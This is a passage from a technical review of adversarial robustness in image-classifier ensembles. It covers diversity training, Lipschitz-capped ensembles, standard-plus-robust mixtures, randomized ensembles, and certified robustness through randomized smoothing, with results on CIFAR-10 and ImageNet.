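The combination's lead under transfer attacks comes entirely from its higher clean accuracy. At 0.03, the combination keeps 92% of its clean accuracy under transfer attack, compared with 94% for adversarial training alone. Adding DVERGE therefore did not make the adversarially trained ensemble harder to fool.

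### Is limited capacity the reason?

Yang and colleagues attribute these results to the ensemble's limited capacity, since a network of a given size can learn only so many features. Robust features take up capacity that the members could have used for varied non-robust ones, so clean accuracy falls below that of DVERGE alone. The non-robust features also leave less capacity for robust ones, which reduces white-box robustness.

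Adding members made the competition worse, though it should have eased it if capacity were the whole explanation. The combination's white-box deficit at 0.03 was 4.1 points with three members, 6.3 with five and 8.1 with eight, while its lead in clean accuracy was 4.2, 4.8 and 5.6 points. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the loss function. The DVERGE part has one term for every other member, so it grows from two terms to seven, while the adversarial part stays at one. When they halved λ for the eight-member ensemble, clean accuracy fell and robustness at large budgets rose, as one would expect from this explanation.

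The conflict might exist even without a limit on capacity, because an attacker who has the weights can exploit any non-robust feature that a member uses. Training larger members with the same balance between the two losses would help to settle the matter, because the white-box deficit should shrink if capacity is the cause. Yang and colleagues did not run this test.

Yang and colleagues also used different attacks during training in the two cases, choosing whichever gave the best robustness. They attacked the whole ensemble for adversarial training alone, but each member separately for the combination. Some of the 6.3-point deficit may therefore come from giving up joint training, which added about 5 points for Grefenstette and colleagues' pair of networks. Collaborative ensemble adversarial training, which does attack the whole ensemble, later beat an adversarially trained DVERGE ensemble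 on both clean and robust accuracy, so a better trade-off than these figures show is possible.

### GAL with attacks from a fixed network

Kariyappa and Qureshi combined GAL, which pushes the members' gradients apart, with the method of Tramèr and colleagues, in which fixed networks supply the attacks for training. Their version used one fixed network of the same design as the target and single-step attacks of random size. They tested ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10 against five transfer attacks. The figures below are for the most successful attack in each case:

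| Ensemble | Training | Clean | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20s | Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| ResNet-20s | GAL | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| ResNet-20s | Attacks from a fixed network | 87.9% | 65.9% | 30.5% |
| ResNet-20s | Both | 84.7% | 71.3% | 46.3% |
| Mixed designs | Ordinary | 89.7% | 10.6% | 3.1% |
| Mixed designs | GAL | 88.2% | 42.4% | 7.1% |
| Mixed designs | Attacks from a fixed network | 87.4% | 66.9% | 27.9% |
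| Mixed designs | Both | 86.4% | 69.2% | 39.7% |

Combining diversity with adversarial training worked better than either one alone under all five attacks at both budgets. The same was true in a third ensemble, made of small convolutional networks.

At 0.03, the two gains largely overlap. GAL adds 41.4 points to ordinary ResNet-20s but only 5.4 to those trained on attacks. It had little room to add more, because an ensemble with 85% clean accuracy will not do better than that under attack. At 0.09 there is more room, and the methods together raise accuracy by 43.1 points, more than the sum of their separate gains of 8.5 and 27.3. GAL also still lowered the similarity between the members' gradients when they trained on attacks, so that training did not remove the differences GAL needs.

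All this evidence comes from tests against a weak attacker. Kariyappa and Qureshi did not test white-box attacks, query-based attacks or attackers who train substitutes with the same defence, and they did not combine GAL with PGD-based adversarial training. These omissions matter because both methods they combined have since done badly, GAL against attackers who copied the defence and Tramèr and colleagues' method against stronger transfer attacks.

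In white-box tests, Pang and colleagues found that adding ADP, a diversity method, made adversarially trained ensembles more robust against FGSM and three iterated attacks. But their tests of ADP alone greatly overestimated its robustness, and this additional gain may be overestimated too.

### Less sensitive members are more alike

Making each member robust may also make the members more similar, even without adversarial training. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, studied networks with a limit on their sensitivity, or Lipschitz constant. This is the smallest number L for which

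‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for all pictures x and x′. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix A, L is the most by which A can lengthen any input. The sensitivity of a stack of layers is at most the product of the layers' own values. If each of 18 layers can lengthen its input by half, the stack may magnify a perturbation almost 1,500 times. Capping every layer at 1 keeps the whole stack at 1 or below.

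Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained ensembles of three ResNet-18s with different caps on sensitivity. Lowering the cap made each network more robust alone, but it also made an example that fooled one network more likely to fool another. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny later called low sensitivity a "double-edged sword" for ensembles.

They support the finding with a simple bound. Let F and G be two networks whose losses have sensitivity L, and let x̃ be an adversarial example built on F with budget ε. Then

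|R_F(x̃) − R_G(x̃)| ≤ 2Lε + |R_F(x) − R_G(x)|

where R is a network's average loss. An attack can move each loss by at most Lε, so the gap between them can grow by at most 2Lε. If L is small, the two networks have similar losses on attacked pictures, which Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues take as a sign that attacks transfer. But a small L also means that the attack barely raises either loss. The bound therefore doesn't show that a successful attack is more likely to transfer, and the case rests on the measurements.

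Those measurements count only pictures on which the attack fooled the first network, so a higher transfer rate doesn't necessarily mean a weaker ensemble. If an attack fools an ordinary network on every picture and transfers to a second network 60% of the time, it fools both on 60% of pictures. If a cap halves the attack's success on the first network and raises the transfer rate to 80%, the attack fools both on only 40%. The transfer rate may rise because the pictures on which an attack still fools a robust network are hard for any network.

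The choice of measure also helps explain an apparent conflict with *TRS*, whose bound on transfer falls as networks become smoother. That bound applies to the share of all pictures on which an attack succeeds against both networks. Smoothness in *TRS* also means a limit on how fast the gradient changes rather than on how large it is.

The effect of adding members gives a more direct test. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measured accuracy under transfer attacks for ResNet-18s without batch normalisation, a common type of layer that makes the cap less accurate:

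| Members | Ordinary | Capped | Capped, with LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1% | 26.2% | – |
| 3 | 16.4% | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| 9 | 17.0% | 27.5% | 45.1% |

In this test, the cap did not reduce the ensemble's useful diversity, because the ordinary networks had almost none. Going from one network to nine adds only 0.9 points with ordinary networks and 1.3 points with capped ones. The small gain with capped networks fits the view that they have much the same weaknesses.

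### Separating the layers

LOTOS, the remedy that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues propose, keeps the cap and adds a penalty that makes the members' layers respond to different changes. Every layer has an input direction that it lengthens most, its top singular vector, and an attacker gets the largest effect by pushing the input that way. For corresponding layers A and B in two members, with top directions v_A and v_B of length 1, the penalty is

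max(0, ‖A·v_B‖ − m) + max(0, ‖B·v_A‖ − m)

The constant m is the longest output that goes unpenalised, and they found that 0.8 worked well. Suppose A and B have the same top direction, and each gives an output of length 1 for it. Each term is then 0.2, for a total penalty of 0.4. If A instead shrinks B's top direction to length 0.3, and B does the same to A's, the penalty is zero. The training loss is the members' average loss plus a constant times the sum of this penalty over every pair of members and every layer.

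A layer has many directions besides the top one, and separating them all would take too much computation. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues prove that one may be enough for a simple convolutional layer with a single input and output channel. If ‖A·v_B‖ is at most ε for B's top direction, then for B's p-th direction the output of A is at most

√( ε² + π · ‖f‖² · T² · p/n )

where f is A's filter, T the number of values in it and n the number of values in the input. The reason is that a convolution's directions are waves of different frequencies, and it treats neighbouring frequencies alike. The guarantee is limited at the scale of CIFAR-10. For a 3 by 3 filter with ‖f‖ = 0.5 and a 32 by 32 input, it covers about 16 of the 1,024 directions, after which it exceeds the cap of 1 and adds nothing. In experiments, however, separating 15 directions instead of one lowered transfer by less than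 a percentage point.

Two further checks support the method. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues replaced the top directions with random ones, transfer was about as high as with the cap alone. Separating only the first layers worked about as well as separating them all, so the method can be used in ensembles whose members have different designs. The penalty adds about 6% to the training time of capped ResNet-18s, but the cap more than doubles ordinary training time.

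The next table shows how much the cap and the penalty add to three kinds of training. It gives accuracy under transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 for ensembles of three ResNet-18s, this time with batch normalisation:

| Training | No cap | Capped | Capped, with LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.3% | 35.2% | 36.3% |
| *TRS* | 30.8% | 35.9% | 41.5% |
| Adversarial | 60.1% | 60.9% | 61.7% |

LOTOS and the cap together add 6.0 points to ordinary training, 4.9 of them from the cap, and 10.7 points to *TRS*. They add only 1.6 points to adversarial training, not much more than the variation between runs. With DLA, another convolutional design, they add 7.8 points to ordinary training and 3.1 to adversarial training. The defences do not undo each other here, but adversarial training already provides most of the benefit of the cap and LOTOS.

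The adversarial training in this test was probably mild. The ensemble's clean accuracy was 93.1%, well above that of Mądry and colleagues' much larger network. Its accuracy fell by a third under transfer attack, whereas their network lost almost no accuracy on adversarial examples built on an undefended copy. The result may not hold for ensemble members with stronger adversarial training.

The attacker's choice of substitute also greatly affected accuracy. Without batch normalisation, adversarial examples built on an ordinary network left the ordinary ensemble with 19.3% accuracy, the capped one with 39.0% and the LOTOS one with 43.8%. Examples built on a capped network left the same ensembles with 13.6%, 13.9% and 20.5%. An attacker who caps the substitute therefore removes nearly all the benefit of the cap, which is consistent with Zimmer and Karame's finding that attacks transfer well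 between smooth networks. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested neither substitutes trained with LOTOS nor white-box attacks on the whole ensemble.

### One standard and one robust network

Another way around the conflict is to give the two tasks to different networks. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, mix the outputs of a standard network g, trained only for clean accuracy, and an adversarially trained network h. The score of class i is

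fᵢ(x) = ln( (1 − α) · gᵢ(x) + α · hᵢ(x) )

where gᵢ and hᵢ are the probabilities that the two networks give to the class, and α is the weight of the robust network. The logarithm leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged. It turns the result back into the kind of score that standard attacks expect.

An attacker with the weights can make the standard network give a wrong class a probability of 1, which adds 1 − α to that class. The mixture still gives the right answer if the robust network favours the correct class y over every other class j by enough to make up for this:

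h_y − h_j ≥ (1 − α)/α

With α = 0.8, the robust network needs a margin of 0.25. With α below one half, it would need a margin above 1, which is impossible, so the attacker could always succeed by fooling the standard network.

The mixture therefore works only if the robust network is confident when it is right, even under attack, and unsure when it is wrong. Suppose α = 0.8 and the robust network, shown an unaltered picture of a cat, gives "dog" 0.45 and "cat" 0.40. If the standard network gives "cat" a probability of 1, the mixture gives "cat" 0.52 and "dog" 0.36, which corrects the mistake. If an attack makes the standard network give "dog" a probability of 1, while the robust network gives "cat" 0.65 and "dog" 0.25, the mixture still favours "cat", by 0.52 to 0.40. Bai and colleagues found that robust networks tend to have this pattern of confidence. Standard networks are often more confident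 in their mistakes under attack than in their correct answers on clean pictures.

Adaptive smoothing adds a third network that sets α separately for each image. Bai and colleagues adapted this network from a detector of adversarial examples, so that the robust network gets more weight when an image looks attacked. They trained the third network on attacks that included an adaptive version of AutoAttack, because such detectors work best on the kinds of attack they have seen. An unfamiliar attack might still fool it.

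### Sharpening the robust network's confidence

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, drop the third network and rescale the outputs of the other two. The standard network gives its chosen class a probability of 1 and all others 0, so it cannot be more confident when it is wrong. For the robust network, the method works as follows:

1. Standardise the raw scores for each picture to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
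2. Add a constant c and pass the result through GELU, a function that pushes low scores towards zero.
3. Raise the size of each score to the power p, keep its sign and multiply it by s.
4. Convert the scores to probabilities and mix them with the standard network's vote.

On CIFAR-10, the settings were c = −1.1, p = 4, s = 5 and α = 0.999. If the robust network's two highest standardised scores are 2.5 and 0.5, its margin becomes almost exactly 1. If they are 1.3 and 1.25, the margin falls below 0.0001. The threshold (1 − α)/α is about 0.001, so the standard network decides only the second case, where the robust network's top two scores are nearly tied.

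No network needs further training. Bai and colleagues attack the robust network once on a small set of pictures, then try 512 combinations of c, p and s. They choose the combination that leaves the fewest confident mistakes on clean pictures while keeping a required share of the correctly classified attacked pictures above the threshold. That share was 98.5% for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 99% for ImageNet.

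Its all-or-nothing vote gives the standard network no usable gradient, so an ordinary attack could fail for the wrong reason. Bai and colleagues built their attacks on a smooth copy of the system, which used the standard network's actual probabilities and mostly bypassed the rescaling. They then tested the resulting pictures on the real system. The results for this adaptive form of AutoAttack, at budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet, were:

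| Dataset | System | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust network alone | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 95.2% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust network alone | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adaptive smoothing | 85.2% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| ImageNet | Robust network alone | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 81.5% | 58.5% |

The standard networks had 86% to 99% clean accuracy and 0% under attack. Compared with the robust network alone on CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gains 7.9 points of accuracy on clean pictures and loses 0.9 points under attack. It therefore makes fewer mistakes unless the attacker alters more than about 90% of the pictures. Adaptive smoothing gains 2 points more than MixedNUTS on clean pictures but loses over four times as much accuracy under attack.

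These robustness figures are more credible than those of most ensembles. The gradient-free part of AutoAttack found no adversarial examples that the gradient-based parts had missed when the attack bypassed the rescaling, but found 12 when it did not. The results also match the design, since keeping 98.5% of the robust network's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 would give 42.0%, close to the measured 41.8%. To fool the mixture, an attacker has to overcome the robust network, whose robustness comes from adversarial training.

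The gain requires extra computation, from 25% more than the robust network alone on CIFAR-10 to twice as much on ImageNet. Bai and colleagues found that a mixture had a better trade-off than a single TRADES network of the same total size on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. But their larger TRADES network was no better than a smaller one, probably because they had not adjusted its training to its size. Gowal and colleagues did get more robustness from larger networks, so the TRADES network was a weak baseline.

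### Later mixtures

*Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) applies the same idea to networks that send each image to a few of their many internal experts. It linearly combines a standard and a robust network of this type, derives bounds on the pair's robustness, and trains the two together in alternating steps. Joint training loses the main convenience of MixedNUTS, which works with networks that other people have already trained.

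*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts the mixture inside one network, with two classifiers that share the same internal features. One is the usual final layer, which is accurate but sensitive. The other assigns a picture to the class with the nearest prototype, meaning that class's typical features, and is more robust but less precise. In a first version, the sensitive classifier's predictions determined the prototypes for each batch of pictures. This version only appeared robust, because the step that picks the most likely class kept the attack from finding the weakness. The final method combines the batch's prototypes with a learned component and has its own test procedure. MixedNUTS contains a similar step, the standard network's all-or-nothing vote, so its results depend heavily on the attack that bypasses that step.

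## What can be proved about ensembles

A better attack can lower any of the robust accuracies given so far, but a theorem can cover every attack within a budget. The theorems about ensembles in earlier sections don't give this guarantee for a particular picture, because iGAT's concerns errors on fixed pictures and the transfer bound in *TRS* depends on worst-case constants that are hard to measure. There are stronger results for ensembles that pick one member at random for each picture, and for those that average their members' outputs over many noisy copies of it.

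### Picking a member at random

Suppose a system has k members and picks one with equal probability each time it receives a picture. The attacker knows all the weights but has to submit the altered picture before the system picks. If every permitted perturbation fools at most one member, the attack succeeds with probability 1/k, or 20% for five members. If one perturbation fools all of them, the attack always succeeds and the random choice gains nothing. In general, the probability of success is

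max over δ of Σᵢ αᵢ · 1[fᵢ(x + δ) ≠ y]

where αᵢ is the probability of picking member i, and 1[…] equals 1 if that member mislabels the picture and 0 otherwise. The average over all pictures is the system's adversarial risk η, and its robust accuracy is 1 − η.

Only one network has to run for each picture, but an attacker may be able to try again. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

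### A mixture that beats any single classifier

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that a random mixture of classifiers can beat any single classifier under certain conditions. They consider a two-class problem with an attacker who makes no random choices and incurs a penalty λ, between 0 and 1, for every image changed. For any classifier h₁, they construct a second classifier h₂ such that a mixture of the two leaves the attacker with a smaller net gain than h₁ alone.

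The best attack on h₁ pushes every image within the budget of h₁'s decision boundary across it. The pushed images land in a strip along the boundary, so h₂ gives the opposite answer to h₁ throughout that strip. This attack then fools h₁ but not h₂.

Suppose λ = 0.3 and the system picks h₁ with probability α = 0.8. Against h₁ alone, the attacker gains 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 on each picture in the strip. Against the mixture, the attacker gains only 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 by pushing the picture, and 0.2 by leaving it alone, because h₂ gets it wrong without any attack. The mixture also has a new weakness: the attacker can push pictures from just outside the strip into it, where h₂ is wrong. This succeeds with probability 0.2 but carries a penalty of 0.3, so it isn't worth doing. The argument relies on the theorem's requirement that α be larger than both λ and 1 − λ.

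A real attacker may face no penalty for changing another picture, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee. A mixture can still be more robust than a single classifier, depending on where the pictures lie in input space. In an illustration by Pinot and colleagues, attacks succeed on 8 points against the original classifier, on 7 after adversarial training, and on an average of 6.5 against an equal mixture of the two.

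Pinot and colleagues turned the idea into a training method called boosted adversarial training (BAT). It adversarially trains one network, attacks it, and trains a second network normally on the resulting images. A mixture with a 20% chance of picking the second network had 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at an L∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 42% for the first network alone. They note that the method provides no certified accuracy.

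### Why PGD overrated these mixtures

The improvement disappeared under a better attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* traces the error to PGD raising the average of the members' losses. A perturbation that raises every member's loss a little may fool none of them.

Suppose two linear classifiers respond to directions at right angles, each with a lead of 0.8 for the correct class, and an attacker can move the image a Euclidean distance of 1. Moving straight towards one boundary fools that classifier, so the attack succeeds half the time. Moving diagonally lowers both leads by 0.71 and fools neither. But the diagonal move gives a higher average logistic loss, 0.65 against 0.58, so PGD moves diagonally. A more thorough search for the highest loss doesn't help. In the re-test, the mixture looked slightly more robust with ten random restarts than with a single run.

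The replacement attack, called ARC, goes through the members one at a time, starting with the one the system picks most often. It tries to change the picture just enough to fool each member, and keeps the change only if the mixture's expected accuracy doesn't rise. For linear classifiers that all classify the original picture correctly, ARC provably finds a successful perturbation whenever one exists. For deep networks, it uses a linear approximation at every step, and the proof doesn't apply.

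The table gives robust accuracy for BAT mixtures of two networks:

| Dataset and network | Norm and budget | First network alone | Mixture, PGD | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | L∞, 8/255 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | L2, 128/255 | 62.4% | 69.2% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | L∞, 8/255 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | L∞, 4/255 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

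Every mixture was worse than its first network alone. The PGD figures were also impossibly high if, as later work by the same researchers states, an attacker can fool BAT's second network on every picture. In these tests the system picked the first network about 90% of the time. On the 45.7% of pictures where the first ResNet-20 resists attack, the attacker can fool the second network and leave an accuracy of 0.9. On the rest, the attacker can fool the first network and leave at most 0.1, so the mixture's robust accuracy can't exceed 46.5%. The 40.7% under ARC is close to 0.9 × 45.7%, or 41.1%, so the second network contributed almost nothing.

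A random mixture of three DVERGE networks did worse. Each network classified about 87% of images correctly when the perturbation targeted another member, so an attacker who targets one member at a time would leave the mixture with about 58% accuracy. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the mixture's accuracy was 43.4% under PGD and 14.9% under ARC.

### Exact conditions for a gain

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when mixing two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be their adversarial risks, and let P be the share of pictures on which an attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same perturbation. Mixing helps if and only if

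P > |η₁ − η₂|

In that case, picking each classifier half the time is best and gives a risk of ½(η₁ + η₂ − P). Otherwise the defender should always use the better classifier. Suppose the risks are 50% and 54%. An equal mixture has a risk of 47% if P is 10%, but 50.5% if P is 3%, which is slightly worse than the better classifier's risk. A 90–10 split like BAT's is never the only best choice.

They also prove limits for any number of members. If the members' risks in ascending order are η₁ to η_M, the mixture's risk is at least the smallest value of η_k/k and at most η_M. A random mixture is therefore never worse than its worst member, but averaging has no such guarantee. Suppose three networks each fail on a different 10% of pictures, with extreme confidence. If the system averages raw scores, the one wrong network can outweigh the two correct ones on all of those pictures, which gives a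 risk of 30%. Picking a network at random keeps the risk at 10%.

Their training method, BARRE, starts with one adversarially trained network. Each new network begins as a copy of the previous one and trains on attacks against the whole mixture, including itself. The method regularly recalculates the best probability for picking each network. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ARC, at an L∞ budget of 8/255:

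| Network | One, adversarially trained | Random pick, trained separately | Random pick, BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 5 members | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| MobileNetV1, 5 members | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18, 4 members | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |

Most of the gain comes from picking among separately trained networks. The four-member ResNet-18 mixture also matched an averaged ensemble of four trained by margin boosting, which had 52.2% under the same attack and took four times as much computation to run. For a system that can store several networks but run only one, choosing at random looks like an improvement that needs little extra computation, but the improvement is modest. If five members each had a risk of 58%, the theorem would allow their mixture a risk as low as 11.6%, while the ResNet-20 mixture's was 52.6%. Mistakes on clean pictures account for about 24 points of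 that risk, and most of the rest probably comes from weaknesses the networks share.

### Randomised smoothing

The theorems about random mixtures hold for any classifiers, but the risks in them have to be estimated for real networks by running attacks, so a better attack can still change the result. Randomised smoothing instead gives a guarantee for an individual image. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each one, and returns the most common label.

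Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this answer can withstand. The noise on each pixel value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the classifier gives the top class to a share p_A of all possible noisy copies and the runner-up to a share p_B, no perturbation with an L2 length below

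R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice p_B is usually set to its highest possible value, 1 − p_A, so that R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25, raising p_A from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the certified radius from 0.21 to 0.32.

The proof is based on the worst classifier consistent with the known value of p_A. Moving the image by a distance d shifts all its noisy copies equally. The worst classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to this shift, and the top class still keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which is above one half as long as d is less than R. The proof requires no assumptions about the classifier, which can be a single network or an ensemble.

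Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates a lower limit by sampling. A common choice is 100,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, which leaves up to a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on p_A is about 0.99993, which caps the radius R at about 3.8σ. More noise allows larger certificates but makes the images harder to classify.

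*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) combines smoothing with adversarial training by attacking the smoothed classifier during training. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy, the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified, from 49% to 56% at an L2 radius of 127/255.

### Why averaging enlarges the certificate

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, explain why an ensemble can certify larger changes. The correct class's lead over a rival class varies from one noisy copy to the next, and a network gets a copy wrong when the lead falls below zero. Averaging k networks keeps the average lead the same but multiplies its variance by

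(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k

where ζ is the correlation between the networks' leads. As k grows, this factor approaches ζ, because the shared variation remains, as the shared weaknesses did in the earlier linear example.

Suppose the correct class's lead follows a normal distribution and one network labels 80% of the noisy copies correctly, so p_A is 0.8. Averaging five such networks with a correlation of 0.3 reduces the variance to 44% of a single network's and raises p_A to about 0.9. With a correlation of 0.8, p_A rises only to 0.82. Averaging lowers p_A on pictures where the networks favour the wrong class on average, because fewer noisy copies then get the right label by chance.

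The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a single ResNet-110 and for an ensemble of ten, with σ = 0.5. Consistency training rewards a network for giving the same answer on different noisy copies of an image. SmoothAdv is the adversarial training method from 2019.

| Training | Networks | No attack | L2 radius 0.5 | L2 radius 1.0 | L2 radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy pictures only | 1 | 65.8% | 42.2% | 22.0% | 6.6% |
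| Noisy pictures only | 10 | 69.0% | 49.8% | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Consistency | 1 | 63.2% | 48.8% | 36.0% | 16.4% |
| Consistency | 10 | 65.0% | 49.4% | 38.6% | 19.8% |
| SmoothAdv | 1 | 52.6% | 46.0% | 37.2% | 23.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 10 | 52.4% | 45.8% | 38.8% | 25.0% |

At a radius of 1.0, an ensemble of ten networks adds 7.8 points with the simplest training but only 1.6 with SmoothAdv. Adversarial training alone adds 15.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 13.2 points. The gains from the two methods therefore overlap here as well, and adversarial training provides most of the gain at large radii. The test used 500 pictures, so 1.6 points corresponds to eight pictures.

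Adding networks to an ensemble helps more than drawing more noisy samples for a single network. In one modelled example, going from 1 network to 50 raised the expected certified radius by 191%, while giving one network 50 times as many noisy copies of the image raised it by 28%. An ensemble of three ResNet-20s also outperformed a single ResNet-110, which has about twice as many weights as the three combined, when both were trained only on noisy images.

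Horváth and colleagues save computing time by stopping once the first few members agree. Stopping when two members agreed kept 81% of the gain from ten, in less than a third of the time. Unlike the stopping rule in Jung and Song's pruned ensemble, this one can't inflate the result, because the certificate holds for any classifier.

### When diversity helps

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, a different group from the designers of DVERGE, asked what members need to have in common and where they should differ. Let each member's margin be its confidence in the correct class minus its confidence in a rival class. An equally weighted ensemble withstands every change up to an L2 length of r if, for every rival class,

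length of the average gradient ≤ (average margin)/r − βr

The gradient here is taken of the margin with respect to the image, and β limits how fast the members' gradients can change. Changing the minus sign in the inequality to a plus gives a condition that every such ensemble must meet. When β is small, the two conditions are nearly the same, so robustness depends on large margins and on gradients that partly cancel.

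Suppose two linear members each have a margin of 0.6 and a gradient of length 1. If the gradients point the same way, the ensemble withstands changes of length up to 0.6. If they are at right angles, the average gradient has length 0.71 and the limit rises to 0.85. This gain holds against every attack, whereas low transfer measured with one attack may not hold against others. The guarantee depends on the members being linear.

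Ordinary networks have a very large β. Averaging a network's confidence over noise guarantees a β of at most 2/σ², but this is still too large for the condition to give useful certificates. Even with a perfect margin of 1 and gradients that cancel completely, the condition would certify a radius of only 0.71σ. Yang and colleagues therefore use the theorem to design their training method, which rewards large margins and gradients that cancel on noisy pictures. They certify the result with Cohen and colleagues' formula.

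On CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 1.5, certified accuracy was 21.9% for one network, 24.2% for a plain average of three and 30.3% for three trained with this method. At a radius of 2.0, the method reached 20.3%, compared with a previous best of 16.0%. Diversity seems to help, but the quality of the members matters too. A plain average of ten SmoothAdv networks reached 30.4% at 1.5, while a single SmoothAdv network reached 28.0%.

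Members can also differ in how they were trained. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) shows that mixing two training methods works better than using one if the outputs of differently trained networks are less correlated than those of networks trained the same way. Whether they are depends on the methods, so mixing does not necessarily help.

Certificates for the members may not hold for the ensemble. A cascade runs its members in order and uses the first one that can certify its answer. Mangal and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that the resulting certificates can be false. Suppose the first member can't certify a picture but the second certifies it as a dog. After a small permitted change, the first member may certify the picture as a cat, which changes the cascade's answer. Smoothing avoids this by combining the members first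 and certifying the combined answer.

### CEAR

The most recent of these methods is *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, June 2026), which trains five networks, each with a different amount of noise, on labels that record a teacher network's estimates of how similar the classes are. It combines the networks' predictions in one of two ways. The first takes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the predictions, which limits the influence of an outlier. The second gives more weight to networks with higher certified accuracy. The certificate is Cohen and colleagues' formula applied to the whole ensemble.

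They compared CEAR with a single smoothed network and with SWEEN, the weighted ensemble from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (2020). On CIFAR-10 the certified accuracies were:

| L2 radius | σ | One network | SWEEN | Best version of CEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 37% | 46% | 51% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 11% | 16% | 20% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1% | 4% | 8% |

The 51% comes from a version that gives every member the same amount of noise, so varying the noise doesn't explain the gain at small radii. Varying the noise seems to matter more at large radii. At a radius of 1.0 with σ = 1.0, the weighted version had 20% with varied noise and 15% without.

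Other ensembles have achieved higher certified accuracy than CEAR. At a radius of 1.0, CEAR's best result across all noise levels was 25%, compared with 38.8% for the ten SmoothAdv networks. At 2.0, it reached 8%, well below the 20.3% from diversity training in 2021. Sadig and colleagues did not compare CEAR with either method.

They also report that attacks at an L∞ budget of 0.03 succeeded 46% of the time against CEAR and 97% against a single network. The comparison is unfair because the attacker built the examples on one member of CEAR at a time but attacked the single network directly. CEAR also adds noise, partly to hide its gradients, so gradient masking may explain some of the difference, though it doesn't affect CEAR's certificates.

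### Certified sizes and tested budgets

Most attacks in earlier sections had an L∞ budget, while these certificates use the L2 norm. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the change has an L2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or 1.74. A certificate for an L2 radius of 1.75 therefore covers every attack within the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. A certificate for a radius of 0.5 guarantees protection only up to an L∞ budget of about 2.3/255.

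Pinot and colleagues chose their budgets so that the L2 ball, with radius 0.8, and the L∞ ball, with radius 0.03, have the same volume. But equal volume doesn't mean that one ball contains the other. PGD tends to push most values to the edge of the L∞ budget, which produces changes with an L2 norm about twice the 0.8 radius.

| CIFAR-10 result | Norm and size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues' network under AutoAttack | L∞, 8/255 | 73.7% |
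| Ten smoothed SmoothAdv networks, certified | L2, 1.75 | 25.0% |
| One adversarially trained ResNet-18 under PGD | L2, 128/255 | 69.2% |
| CEAR, certified | L2, 0.5 | 51% |

Part of the gap between the tested and the certified figures comes from the smoothed networks' lower clean accuracy. The ten SmoothAdv networks classify only 52.4% of unattacked pictures correctly, so they could not have matched the 73.7% record. They were also trained without the hundreds of millions of synthetic pictures used to achieve it. The rest of the gap could reflect successful attacks that nobody has found or robust classifications that the method can't certify, and these figures don't distinguish between the two.

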